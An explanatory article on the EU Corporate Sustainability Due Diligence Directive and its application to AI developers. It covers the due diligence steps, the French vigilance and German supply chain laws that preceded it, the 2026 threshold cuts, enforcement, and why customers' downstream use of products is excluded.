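# The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and AI developers

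## What due diligence requires, and the French and German laws that came first

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) is a European Union law that requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and part of the business chain around them, and to take measures against what they find. The law, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), dates from 13 June 2024, but the text in force since 18 March 2026 is a much reduced version. Because it is a directive, each member state must first write it into national law, a step called transposition. Companies must comply from 26 July 2029. No authority or court has yet applied its duties to an AI developer.

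The Directive applies to companies above a certain size (for EU companies, broadly, more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion) in nearly every industry. It can therefore cover AI developers, meaning companies that train AI models and offer them as products or services. Much of the harm that people fear from these companies would happen after the sale. For example, a recruitment firm might buy access to a model and use it to filter job applications in a way that shuts out one ethnic group. The developer would not have run the filter and might never hear of it. Does the Directive require the developer to do anything?

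### Due diligence before it was law

Due diligence originally meant the checks a buyer makes before a purchase. Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company identifies, prevents, ends and remedies harm connected with its business. It focuses on risks to other people rather than to the company. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, included the same process in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, and in 2023 it expressly extended the recommendations to the sale, licensing and use of technology.

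Both texts are voluntary and apply to businesses of every size. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis for two campaigning organisations, notes that international standards cover the full chain, both upstream (what goes into making a product or service) and downstream (what happens to it after it leaves the company). Under the Guiding Principles, a company has some responsibility even for harm it did not contribute to, if a business relationship links its products to that harm. The recruitment example is therefore fairly easy to resolve under the voluntary standards. The developer should look for this kind of misuse and use whatever influence it has over the customer.

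Brunk (2026), in *Zivilrechtliche Fragen zur Umsetzung der EU-Lieferkettenrichtlinie*, describes the Directive as making the due diligence set out in the Guiding Principles binding across the EU. That is right about the process, but the Directive's reach is narrower than that of the Guiding Principles. Van den Berghe and colleagues criticize gaps in its coverage of harm from the use, sale and disposal of products.

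### The Directive's steps

Articles 7 to 16 set out the process. The running example here is a developer whose contractor abroad pays people to label violent images for training data.

The developer begins by writing a policy after consulting its employees (Article 7). The policy has to describe the company's approach and contain a code of conduct for the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners. The company reviews the policy at least every two years.

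Next, the company looks for adverse impacts, the Directive's term for harm to the human rights and environmental interests it protects (Article 8). It starts with a scoping exercise, using only reasonably available information, to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth. Scoping would probably identify the labelling of violent images as one such area, and the in-depth assessment would cover pay, hours and psychological care. The developer may request only necessary information from its contractor and, if the contractor has fewer than 5,000 employees, only what the developer cannot reasonably get in another way.

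A company that cannot deal with all the impacts at once ranks them by severity and likelihood and starts with the most severe and most likely (Article 9). Severity means the scale and scope of the harm and how hard it is to undo. A company faces no penalty merely because it has not yet reached a less significant impact.

For harm that may happen, the duty is to prevent it or, failing that, to mitigate it (Article 10). For harm that is already happening, the duty is to end it or at least minimise it (Article 11). What the company has to do depends on whether it causes the harm alone, causes it jointly with a partner, or has a partner that causes it alone. Its influence over the partner matters too. The listed measures include:

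- an action plan with deadlines and indicators;
- contractual assurances from partners;
- investment in facilities or processes;
- changes to the company's own strategy, including its purchasing, design and distribution practices;
- support for small partners that could not otherwise comply.

The developer in the example might pay more per image so that the contractor can shorten shifts. As a last resort, the developer must stop signing or extending contracts with the contractor. It must also suspend the existing relationship where the governing law allows, unless suspension would do manifestly more harm than the problem.

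Under Article 12, a company that caused the harm, alone or jointly, must restore the people affected as nearly as possible to their earlier situation, which can mean paying them. If the contractor alone caused the harm, the developer may offer a remedy but does not have to.

Alongside these steps, the company must consult stakeholders when it gathers information, draws up action plans and decides on remedies (Article 13). It must also run a complaints procedure open to people affected by the harm, trade unions and others (Article 14). A well-founded complaint counts as an identified impact, so the company must act on it. At least every five years, and after any significant change, the company must check whether its measures work (Article 15). It must also publish an annual statement, unless it already reports under the EU's separate sustainability reporting rules (Article 16).

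The Directive requires companies to take "appropriate measures" throughout, not to guarantee a result. It defines these as measures that can effectively address the harm, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are "reasonably available to the company". A developer that took all these steps could therefore have complied in full even if the work still traumatised a labeller, but not if it had never looked for such harm.

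### France: the vigilance plan

France made due diligence compulsory seven years before the EU directive. The French Parliament's *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017), known in English as the Duty of Vigilance Law, applies, regardless of turnover, to French companies that for two years running have at least 5,000 employees in France, counting subsidiaries, or at least 10,000 worldwide.

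Each of these companies must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out effectively. The plan contains a map of the risks, procedures for assessing subsidiaries and suppliers, measures against serious harm, an alert mechanism, and a system for monitoring whether the measures work. It must cover risks from the activities of the company itself, the companies it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an "established commercial relationship", but it need not cover risks from the activities of customers.

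The law is enforced through the courts, without a supervisory agency. Anyone with a legitimate interest can serve formal notice on a company, wait three months and then ask a court to order compliance, with a periodic penalty if necessary. A company must also pay for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. The original bill included fines as well, but the Constitutional Council struck them out. No court awarded damages under the law until 12 March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The court awarded very small sums in a case against the cosmetics company Group Rocher, whose Turkish subsidiary had dismissed 132 unionised workers in 2018.

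The most instructive French dispute for a technology company concerns IDEMIA, a French maker of biometric identity systems. In 2018 IDEMIA agreed to supply the Kenyan government with equipment for a national digital identity scheme, NIIMS, also known as Huduma Namba. Kenyans were to need the scheme's "service number" to use public services. According to Biometric Update's *NGOs sue Idemia for failing to consider human rights risks*, the company supplied biometric capture kits in 2018 and 2019.

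The Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum and the French group Data Rights sued IDEMIA. According to the Kenyan commission's account at the time, they argued that the scheme could exclude marginalised people who already struggle to register, and that a central store of data without proper checks invites surveillance. They said IDEMIA had sold the technology without due diligence on these risks. Their lawyers argued that the plan itself ignored the risks of the technology's use. IDEMIA disputed the claim's "terms and purpose".

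The claimants feared harm from what a government customer would do with IDEMIA's product after delivery. The relationship between the AI developer and the recruitment firm is similar. Because the law does not mention customers, the claimants had to treat the risks from the government's use as risks of IDEMIA's own business.

The case was settled before any judge decided whether the claimants were right. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements in settlement* lists formal notices in January 2021 and April 2022, a petition to the Paris courts in July 2022, and then mediation. The Commission's settlement notice, *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID system's human rights risks* (2023), is dated 1 August 2023. IDEMIA expanded the part of its plan on digital identity safeguards and took up several, but not all, of the claimants' comments.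 The two sides did not agree on key provisions about exclusion, which had been central to the complaint, and the Commission's legal officer called the result "still far from what we hoped for". In its plan for 2022, IDEMIA (2023) does list personal data and privacy among the human rights risks of its activities. Such settlements are rare. When Clifford Chance (2025) reported another, IDEMIA's was the only earlier example.

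A court did rule on customers' use three years later, after environmental groups and the city of Paris sued TotalEnergies because its plan left out the greenhouse gases that customers emit when they burn its fuel. The company asked the court to rule that the law does not cover risks from its customers' activities, as the Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026) records, but the court refused. According to the translation in Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), the court found that these emissions have an established causal link with energy production and that TotalEnergies can influence them, so they "form part of the adverse impacts resulting from the Group's own activities". The court gave the company six months to map the risk and add measures against it. It declined to set an emissions target because the law requires reasonable measures and leaves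 the choice of measures largely to the company. TotalEnergies has appealed but must comply in the meantime, and MLex's *TotalEnergies must include emissions from product use in risk plan* (2026) reports a follow-up hearing in January 2027.

The IDEMIA claimants needed this reasoning, but it came too late for them. It is uncertain how far it extends beyond fuel. NYU Stern's *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that it might apply to any company whose customers cause significant emissions with its products, but that is still limited to emissions. Fuel is made to be burned, so the causal link is hard to deny. A biometric kit or an AI model has many uses, most of them harmless, so a claimant would have to show why the harmful one was foreseeable. Influence might be easier to show for an AI developer than it was for an oil company, since a developer can often cut off a customer that uses the model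 through the developer's servers.

### Germany: the Supply Chain Act

The German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) has been in force since 1 January 2023. It first applied to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and the threshold fell to 1,000 in 2024. It can also cover foreign companies with a German branch.

The German Act requires a company to analyse risks and take preventive measures in its own business and among its direct suppliers. For indirect suppliers, those further up the chain, the company generally has to act only once it has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation. The supply chain in the Act ends with delivery to the end customer, and the duties concern suppliers. A company has no duty under the Act regarding what customers then do with the product, so a complaint like the one against IDEMIA would have had little legal basis.

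Enforcement also differs from the French model. A public authority, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), checks compliance and can impose fines. Jones Day's *German Regulator Adjusts Enforcement Practice Regarding the German Supply Chain Act* notes that the Act doesn't provide for private enforcement, so there is little enforcement unless BAFA acts.

That weakness has mattered since the government turned against the Act. On 3 September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish the annual reports retroactively and, by WPK's count in *Immediate relief for companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, nine of the thirteen offences that carry fines. The bill would keep the due diligence duties. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the economics ministry, without waiting for parliament,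 told BAFA on 26 September to pursue only "serious" violations, and that the online reporting form went offline in November. The Bundestag, the German parliament, debated the bill on 16 January 2026. It had not voted by 19 August, according to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, which also reports that only 38 people at BAFA were working on supply chain controls, in a department with 101 posts.

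The bill was a stopgap, since a new law transposing the Directive is to replace the LkSG altogether. In July 2026 the governing parties agreed to transpose the Directive that autumn "one to one", without national additions. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, puts the number of companies left under the law at 150.

Whether Germany may cut back this far is disputed. Grabosch (2026), in *Kurzgutachten*, an opinion for a coalition that campaigns for the Act, argues that international and European law limit any weakening of existing protection. The Directive's text gives this argument little support. Article 1(2) says that the Directive is no ground for lowering national protection, but the 2026 amendment added a sentence that lets member states adjust existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match the Directive. Grabosch's argument therefore depends on a higher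 rule that overrides the amendment, and he suggests that the amendment may itself be unlawful.

### What the Directive took from each

The Paris Court of Justice described the Directive's provisions as "inspired by" the French law. The German government, in the Bundestag papers for its bill, described the Directive as closely following the LkSG on important points.

The directive takes its basic design from the French law, making a parent company answer for its own activities and those of its subsidiaries and business partners. The 2024 text also followed the French law on civil liability, obliging every member state to let victims sue for damages. Rühl (2026) explains in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that the 2026 revision removed that obligation and left the matter to national law.

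The directive's supervisory authority with power to penalise and its annex of protected rights and treaties come from the German law. The directive nearly adopted Germany's tiered duties as well. Forum CSR's *CSDDD after the omnibus* describes a proposal to confine in-depth assessment to direct partners unless the company had "plausible information" about others. Little of this remains in the final text, which lets a company start with the areas that involve direct partners where harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas.

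In its treatment of customers, the Directive is closer to the German law than to the French law as the Paris court now reads it. The part of the business chain that due diligence must cover, called the "chain of activities", includes some downstream distribution, transport and storage, but the definition does not mention use by customers. The French law has a similar gap, which the claimants got around by relying on the phrase "activities of the company". The nearest equivalent in the Directive is "own operations", a term the Directive does not define.

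## Which AI companies are covered after the 2026 changes, and how the duty is enforced

Only a developer above the size thresholds has any duties under the Directive, and the 2026 amendment, Directive (EU) 2026/470, raised those thresholds sharply. Clifford Chance (2026) sets out the old and new figures:

| | 2024 text | Since Directive (EU) 2026/470 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover worldwide | Over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
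| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU, no employee test | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU, no employee test |

A company can also be covered because of its franchising or licensing agreements if its royalties exceed €75 million and its turnover exceeds €275 million. For a non-EU company, both amounts must be generated in the EU. The agreements must give the businesses a common identity, a common business concept and uniform methods, as in a hotel or fast-food chain. A firm that pays for access to an AI model normally keeps its own name and methods, so few developers would be covered this way.

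### Groups and the two-year rule

The Directive also covers a company that doesn't meet the thresholds on its own if it is the ultimate parent of a group that meets them on consolidated figures. A technology group therefore can't avoid the Directive by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Alphabet, for example, must include its subsidiary Google DeepMind in its due diligence, regardless of how many people DeepMind employs.

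A company is part of a group if the parent company controls it. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, but a minority stake without control does not make a developer the investor's subsidiary, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to be tested on their own figures.

The Directive applies to a company only once it has met the conditions for two consecutive financial years, and stops applying only once the company has failed to meet them for two. The test uses the latest financial year for which accounts exist or should exist for EU companies, and "the financial year preceding the last financial year" for non-EU companies.

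Suppose a US developer earns €1 billion in the EU in 2026, €2 billion in 2027 and €3 billion in 2028. When the duties start in July 2029, its last financial year is 2028. The test uses revenue from the year before that, 2027, so the developer passes. The two-year rule is harder to apply. On one reading, sales made in 2026 already count, because the developer must also have passed the same test a year earlier, based on 2026 revenue. It would have failed, so its duties would begin only in 2030. On another reading, 2027 and 2028 are the two consecutive years, and the developer has duties from July 2029. The Directive doesn't settle this, although national laws might.

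### Which developers pass

The best public list of companies above the thresholds is the *CSDDD Datahub* (2025) from SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinationals. The list, which SOMO updated in April and June 2026, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all under the non-EU test. It also names the EU subsidiaries through which each group qualifies, such as Google Ireland, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Meta Platforms Ireland. It lists fifteen for Microsoft, including LinkedIn's Irish company.

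Subsidiaries' accounts are an imperfect measure of EU revenue because an Irish subsidiary may also book sales to customers outside the EU. SOMO has to rely on them because most companies do not report their EU revenue separately. The problem hardly matters for these four groups, whose EU revenue is far above the €1.5 billion threshold.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's coverage is less certain. Neither is on SOMO's list, but the list uses past accounts, and both companies have grown very quickly. OpenAI is American, and so is Anthropic, a Delaware company according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so only their EU turnover counts. Each now earns more than €10 billion a year worldwide. A developer with €10 billion in revenue would meet the threshold if 15% came from the EU, and one with €30 billion would need only 5%. Both companies will therefore probably have duties in 2029, but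 this is an estimate based on their worldwide revenue, not on reported EU figures.

SAP, the German software company, is clearly covered, with more than 100,000 employees and more than €30 billion in annual revenue. EU companies are covered only if they meet both an employee threshold and a revenue threshold, so Mistral, the French developer, has no duties under the Directive as long as it has fewer than 5,000 employees, however much it earns. An American company with the same number of employees as Mistral would have duties if its sales in the EU exceeded €1.5 billion.

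Chinese developers that give their models away are mostly outside the Directive. When someone in the EU downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) for free, the developer earns no turnover that would count toward the threshold. A developer inside a large group could still be covered, because all of the group's EU turnover counts. Alibaba, for example, makes the Qwen models and also sells goods to EU consumers through AliExpress. SOMO does not list Alibaba.

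### How Omnibus I raised the thresholds

The 2024 thresholds never took effect. Linklaters' *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* explains that member states originally had until 26 July 2026 to transpose the Directive, and that the first companies would have had to comply a year later. According to OpenGlobalRights' *EU's civil liability rollback*, the European Commission proposed the Omnibus I simplification package on 26 February 2025, after months of concern over "excessive regulatory burden".

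The EU began by postponing the transposition deadline and the first duties by a year, through Directive (EU) 2025/794 of 14 April 2025. This gave the institutions time to negotiate the other changes.

The Commission had not proposed to change the thresholds. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, raised them to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in its position, according to a comparison by the law firm Steptoe. Parliament also backed a large cut in the number of companies covered, adopting its position on 13 November 2025 by 382 votes to 249. The centre-right European People's Party voted alongside the far right, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls unprecedented. The Council and Parliament reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December.

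The result, Directive (EU) 2026/470, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 February 2026. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to transpose the Directive, a year before companies' duties begin. The annual statements start with financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2030.

The number of companies still covered is hard to establish. In 2024 the Commission estimated that the Directive would cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 non-EU companies. SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* now counts 2,907 companies in 1,447 groups, of which 182 are American. The two estimates use different methods, so it is safer to compare SOMO's count with its earlier one. SOMO now counts 974 EU groups, 71% fewer than in its *CSDDD Datahub reveals law covers fewer than 3,400 EU-based corporate groups*, which used the 2024 thresholds.

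The current count of covered companies is rough. Oxfam Germany cites a government estimate of 150 remaining German companies, while SOMO lists 280 German groups. A group can contain several qualifying companies, so the government's figure should be the higher of the two, but it is lower.

Supporters of the cuts wanted to reduce the burden on business and make the EU more competitive. Their argument has some merit, because writing a policy, running a complaints procedure and assessing suppliers cost money even if a company finds nothing wrong, and that expense is a bigger burden for a company with 1,000 employees than for one with 50,000. Smaller companies will still have some of this work, because larger customers will send them questionnaires and contract terms, as Linklaters points out.

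The main objection to the size thresholds is that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. Van den Berghe and colleagues note that the voluntary international standards have no such thresholds, and warn that the Directive's limited coverage could weaken its protection of people and the environment. Frank Bold, one of the two organisations behind their analysis, says that significant parts of textiles, mining and construction are now outside the Directive. The objection is at least as strong for AI, because a developer with a few hundred employees can release a model that millions of people use.

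By 26 July 2031 the Commission must report on whether to return the thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether to treat high-risk sectors separately. Member states can lower the thresholds sooner, because Article 4 stops them from changing most of the due diligence steps but does not cover the thresholds. Van den Berghe and colleagues urge governments to include more companies.

### American pressure to exempt foreign companies

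The United States thinks the cuts did not go far enough. In the trade agreement reached at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, the EU promised to ensure that the Directive would not pose "undue restrictions on transatlantic trade". On 14 August 2026 Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, demanded in a post that the EU "deliver". Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reported that an accompanying statement acknowledged some positive reforms but said they had not fully addressed American concerns. Wälde's *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (2026) reported the same day that the US had also threatened to act if the EU did not rein in its rules.

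ExxonMobil and other American companies had already asked for a complete exemption for foreign firms. By late August the US government wanted this too, according to Abdulla's *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (2026). In November American business groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Their letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), describes the Directive as a threat to the American economy and US sovereignty.

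Talks continue, and *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (Council of the EU, 2026) records that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU trade ministers by video on 30 November to discuss transatlantic trade. An exemption would require another amendment to the Directive, since Article 2(2) expressly covers non-EU companies.

Such an amendment would affect AI developers more than the higher thresholds did, because it would exempt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and probably OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving SAP and a few other European companies covered. An American group's Irish subsidiary would keep its duties only if it met the test for EU companies itself, with more than 5,000 employees. The US reasonably objects that the Directive covers work done far outside the EU, but an exemption would leave European companies with obligations that their American competitors in the same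 market did not have.

New Chinese rules also make compliance harder by restricting the supply chain information that the Directive requires (García Esteban, 2026, *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*). Linklaters dates the rules to April 2026 and warns that audits inside China could lead to countermeasures by the authorities. A developer that buys servers with Chinese parts could therefore find it risky to check how workers made those parts.

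### Supervision and fines

Each member state must name at least one independent authority to supervise companies, and must tell the Commission its choice by 26 July 2028. An EU company answers to the authority in the member state where it has its registered office, so a German authority will supervise SAP.

A US company is supervised by the authority of the member state where it has a branch. If it has no branch, or has branches in several states, it is supervised in the state where it earned the most EU turnover. The big American groups sell largely through subsidiaries, which are separate companies rather than branches, so turnover may often determine the supervisor. The Directive's definition of turnover doesn't specify whether a sale to a German customer counts as German or Irish if a Dublin subsidiary books it. If such sales count as Irish, Ireland could end up supervising much of the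 industry, as it already does under EU data protection law.

A non-EU company must also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. If it doesn't, any member state where it operates can enforce that obligation. The national authorities will form a European network, which can help resolve doubts about which authority is competent. The network must also publish an indicative list of the non-EU companies with duties. Member states will share information about these companies' EU turnover through a secure system, which should eventually settle cases like OpenAI's better than outside estimates can.

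Anyone with objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the rules can submit a "substantiated concern" to any supervisory authority, which must pass it on if another authority has jurisdiction. A data labeller in Kenya could do this without hiring a lawyer or proving any loss. The authority must assess the concern and explain its conclusion. A person with a legitimate interest under national law can ask a court or similar body to review what the authority did or failed to do.

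Authorities can open investigations themselves, demand information and carry out inspections, usually after warning the company. If they find a breach that can be corrected, they must give the company time to correct it, but they can still impose a fine. They can order the company to stop the breach, not repeat it and, where appropriate, remedy the harm. If severe and irreparable harm is imminent, they can impose interim measures.

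National law must set the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. For a parent company that qualifies through its group, the maximum is based on the group's consolidated turnover. The 2024 text required a maximum of at least 5%, according to a comparison by ClientEarth. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is now €3 billion, down from at least €5 billion.

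Actual fines could be much lower than the ceiling. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the company gained from it, and what it spent on prevention and repair. They must keep their penalty decisions public for at least five years. The experience of Germany's BAFA suggests that enforcement will depend more on staffing and political support than on the ceiling.

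### Claims for damages

Fines do not compensate victims, and although an authority can order a company to remedy harm, someone who wants damages will usually have to sue. The 2026 amendment deleted Article 29(1), under which companies could be held liable for damage they caused by intentionally or negligently failing to prevent or end harm. Liability now depends on each country's own law.

The rest of Article 29 still helps people who have a claim under national law:

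- They have a right to full compensation, but not to punitive damages.
- They have at least five years to sue, and the period cannot start until the breach has ended and they know, or should know, about the breach, the harm and who was responsible.
- The cost of suing must not be prohibitive.
- Courts must be able to order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and to order it to stop a breach.

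These guarantees help little if national law doesn't allow a claim. The amendment also deleted a rule that would have made national liability provisions apply even when the law of a non-EU country otherwise governed the case. The governing law is often that of the place where the damage occurred, so a European court could apply Kenyan law to a Kenyan labeller's claim, with no obligation to use the Directive's standard of care. Linklaters considers it unlikely that EU courts would even have jurisdiction if the damage, the event that caused it and all the defendants are outside the EU, which could easily be true of a Kenyan labeller's claim against a Californian developer.

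Rühl argues that member states should create civil liability anyway, because private claims have advantages as a means of enforcement, and should make sure victims can bring them in European courts. Oxfam Germany likewise wants the German parliament to write a replacement for Article 29(1) into German law. They are right that the Directive allows this, since Article 4 lets member states adopt stricter liability rules. France already has such liability under its vigilance law.

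The case for national liability rules is fairly strong. An authority with few staff will miss breaches that victims know about, and fines go to the state rather than to victims. However, rules that differ from country to country would create the patchwork that OpenGlobalRights warns about, with companies facing different risks for the same conduct. An EU-wide rule would have avoided this, but the EU has just abolished it. Germany is unlikely to follow Rühl's advice soon, given its governing parties' "one to one" agreement.

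## Which business partners are covered, and how customers' use was removed

A developer with duties under the Directive must check everything that it and its subsidiaries do. It must check its business partners only for work in its "chain of activities", which Article 3(1)(g) defines as having an upstream part, covering almost everyone who helps to make a product or provide a service, and a downstream part, covering only some of the partners who get a product to the buyer.

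A company can therefore be a business partner without being part of the chain of activities. A recruitment firm that filters job applications with a developer's model is a direct business partner, because the two have a commercial agreement about the developer's product. But filtering applications is not one of the activities in the definition of the chain.

### What counts as upstream and downstream

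The upstream half covers partners' activities "related to the production of goods or the provision of services" by the company. It lists design, extraction, sourcing, manufacture, transport, storage and supply of materials and parts, as well as development of the product or service. The list follows the word "including", so other work can count too. The chain also extends beyond the company's own suppliers. For a clothing maker, it includes the mill that weaves the cloth, the spinner that sells yarn to the mill, and the farm that grows the cotton.

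The downstream half is much narrower. An activity belongs to it only if all of these are true:

- a business partner carries it out;
- it relates to distribution, transport or storage;
- it concerns a product of the company;
- the partner does it "for the company or on behalf of the company";
- the product is not under export control, or no authority has authorised its export yet.

The fourth condition can be hard to apply to a shop that sells the clothes. A shop that sells on commission clearly acts on the maker's behalf, but an independent shop that buys its stock and resells it at its own risk arguably acts for itself. However, "for the company" presumably adds something to "on behalf of the company", and could include any shop with a contract to sell the brand. The Directive defines neither phrase. On any reading, the condition excludes a person who buys a coat and wears it.

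The third condition matters more for AI. The upstream half mentions both goods and services, but the downstream half mentions only a product. Recital 26 of the European Union's *Directive on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024) shows that this was deliberate, since it states that the chain should not include downstream partners' activities "related to the services of the company". Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

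The export exclusion applies to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses and include some cyber-surveillance software. Once a government has authorised the export, the maker no longer has to check the partners who store and deliver the product. According to Recital 25, governments already have to consider the risk of internal repression and serious human rights violations under the export rules. Oddly, this exempts a seller of licensed surveillance software from checks that a clothing maker may have to carry out on its distributor.

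### How use, services and disposal dropped out

The first draft was far broader. The negotiators removed customers' use, downstream services and disposal at different stages:

| Text | Term | Customers' use | Downstream services | Disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, February 2022 | Value chain | Included | Included | Included |
| Council position, December 2022 | Chain of activities | Removed | Removed, with an option for finance | Included, except by consumers |
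| Parliament position, June 2023 | Value chain | Not listed | Included | Included as "waste management", except by consumers |
| Provisional deal, December 2023 | Chain of activities | Out | Out | Included, except by consumers |
| Final text, spring 2024 | Chain of activities | Out | Out | Removed |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) defined the value chain to include "the use and disposal of the product". However, the duties covered only partners with whom the company had an "established business relationship", meaning a lasting one, according to the articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022). A recruitment firm with a yearly subscription to a model would probably have qualified, but somebody who tried a chatbot for an afternoon would not have.

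The member states' governments removed customers' use of products from the draft on 1 December 2022, when they agreed their position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* replaced "value chain" with "chain of activities". Downstream, it kept only distribution, transport, storage and disposal of the product, and only where a partner did this for the company or on its behalf. It also removed services, although each member state could choose to include financial services, and introduced the exclusion for export-controlled products.

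Parliament returned to the term "value chain" in its position of 1 June 2023. Its downstream list included sale, distribution, transport, storage, "waste management" and "the provision of services", but not use. It did not require the partner to act for the company. When the negotiators first met a week later, neither side's definition explicitly included what customers do with a product, although Parliament's wording on services might have covered the clients of a service.

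The negotiators reached a deal on 13 December 2023. The compromise, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (a note dated 2 February 2024), used the Council's narrower concept and still included disposal. For banks and other financial companies, it covered only the upstream part of the chain. Parliament and the Council softened this by jointly stating that finance needed further due diligence rules. The Commission was to report on the question, but Omnibus I has since deleted that duty. The note contains no comparable promise about technology companies.

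The governments then failed twice to approve the deal. The Council passed a narrower version on 15 March 2024, and Parliament followed on 24 April. This version raised the company size thresholds, dropped the special thresholds for high-risk sectors, and no longer covered the disposal of products.

The Directive still contains remnants of earlier wording. Recital 25 says that the Directive should not cover disposal, but its next sentence excludes the "disposal" of export-controlled products, which would be unnecessary if disposal were already excluded. Article 3(1)(f) still counts anyone "to which the company provides services pursuant to point (g)" as a direct partner, but point (g) no longer contains a rule about the recipients of services. A claimant could base an argument on that phrase, but it would be weak given recital 26.

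### Whether companies can answer for their customers

In 2022, some governments wanted to keep the whole value chain and others wanted only the supply chain, so "chain of activities" was a compromise. The main argument for the narrower version was that it was workable. A company chooses its suppliers, can inspect them before it buys, and can threaten to take its business elsewhere. It has less control over a customer who has already paid, and usually none over whoever gets the product next. Industry groups made the same point and warned of duties that no company could fulfil.

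The 2024 recitals contain two further reasons. According to Recital 24, harm to people and the environment occurs "in particular at the level of raw material sourcing and manufacturing". Recital 25 lists other EU laws that cover later stages, including export controls, a ban on trade in equipment for torture and executions, and ecodesign rules.

Recital 24 may be right about clothes, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) argued in a letter to the negotiators, near the end of the talks, that many of the technology sector's most severe human rights risks are downstream. It asked for due diligence on the use of technology by the company "or others".

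The letter's main example was spyware. It said that the potential targets included at least 14 world leaders, and that spyware providers have little obligation to check whether a repeat customer's use is legitimate. It made the same argument about generative AI tools, social media platforms, data centres and others that do not vet their customers with human rights in mind. It also opposed the export exclusion, arguing that companies and their partners too often evade export controls.

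The letter answered the argument about control by noting that technology companies remain in contact with their customers for years through updates and security fixes. It also argued that downstream due diligence was still needed despite the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators had just agreed, because the Act left gaps in accountability and remedy, especially for people outside the EU.

The Directive already adjusts a company's duties to its influence over its partners and lets the company address the worst risks first, which weakens the workability argument. Lack of control over customers was therefore a good reason for lighter duties, but not obviously for having none. A developer with millions of users could, for example, have concentrated on police forces and large employers and left most others alone.

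The governments' argument was stronger for products that a company can no longer control after releasing them. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot update or withdraw downloaded copies, and often doesn't know who has them. The letter's point about updates therefore hardly applies to downloaded models, though it applies well to those that run on the developer's own servers.

### What Omnibus I changed, and what could change next

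The Omnibus I proposal of February 2025 would have weakened the directive's upstream coverage by confining in-depth assessment largely to direct partners (European Commission, 2025). This would have mattered a great deal to AI developers, who rarely deal directly with a mine or chip factory. A developer could have assessed the company that rents it servers and gone no further until somebody brought it evidence of a problem further upstream.

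The EU did not adopt the limit. Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*, a law firm's summary, describes the result as a purely risk-based approach. The areas a company assesses in depth can be at any tier of its chain of activities, and direct partners get priority only when risks are otherwise equal.

The duty is still lighter than it was. According to the recitals of Omnibus I, a company will normally ask its business partners no questions during the initial scoping exercise, and it can comply in full and still miss a harm. Compliant companies could often miss harms deep in the chip supply chain.

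The definition itself has not changed since 2024. The European Union's consolidated text labels each passage by the directive it comes from, and Article 3(1)(g) still has the original directive's label. The Commission's report due by 26 July 2031 must also assess whether the definition "needs to be revised", and can come with a legislative proposal. If the Commission recommended including customers' use, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree and the member states would have to transpose the change, so a new duty is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

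A member state could try to act sooner. Article 4 lists the provisions that national law cannot change, and the definitions, like the thresholds, are not on that list. Recital 31 of the 2024 text also named definitions among the things that states could make stricter. But a government that added customers' use to the definition for all companies would take a legal risk, because it would in effect be rewriting Article 8, which is on the list, and the 2026 recitals rule out national rules that regulate due diligence in general or for an entire sector.

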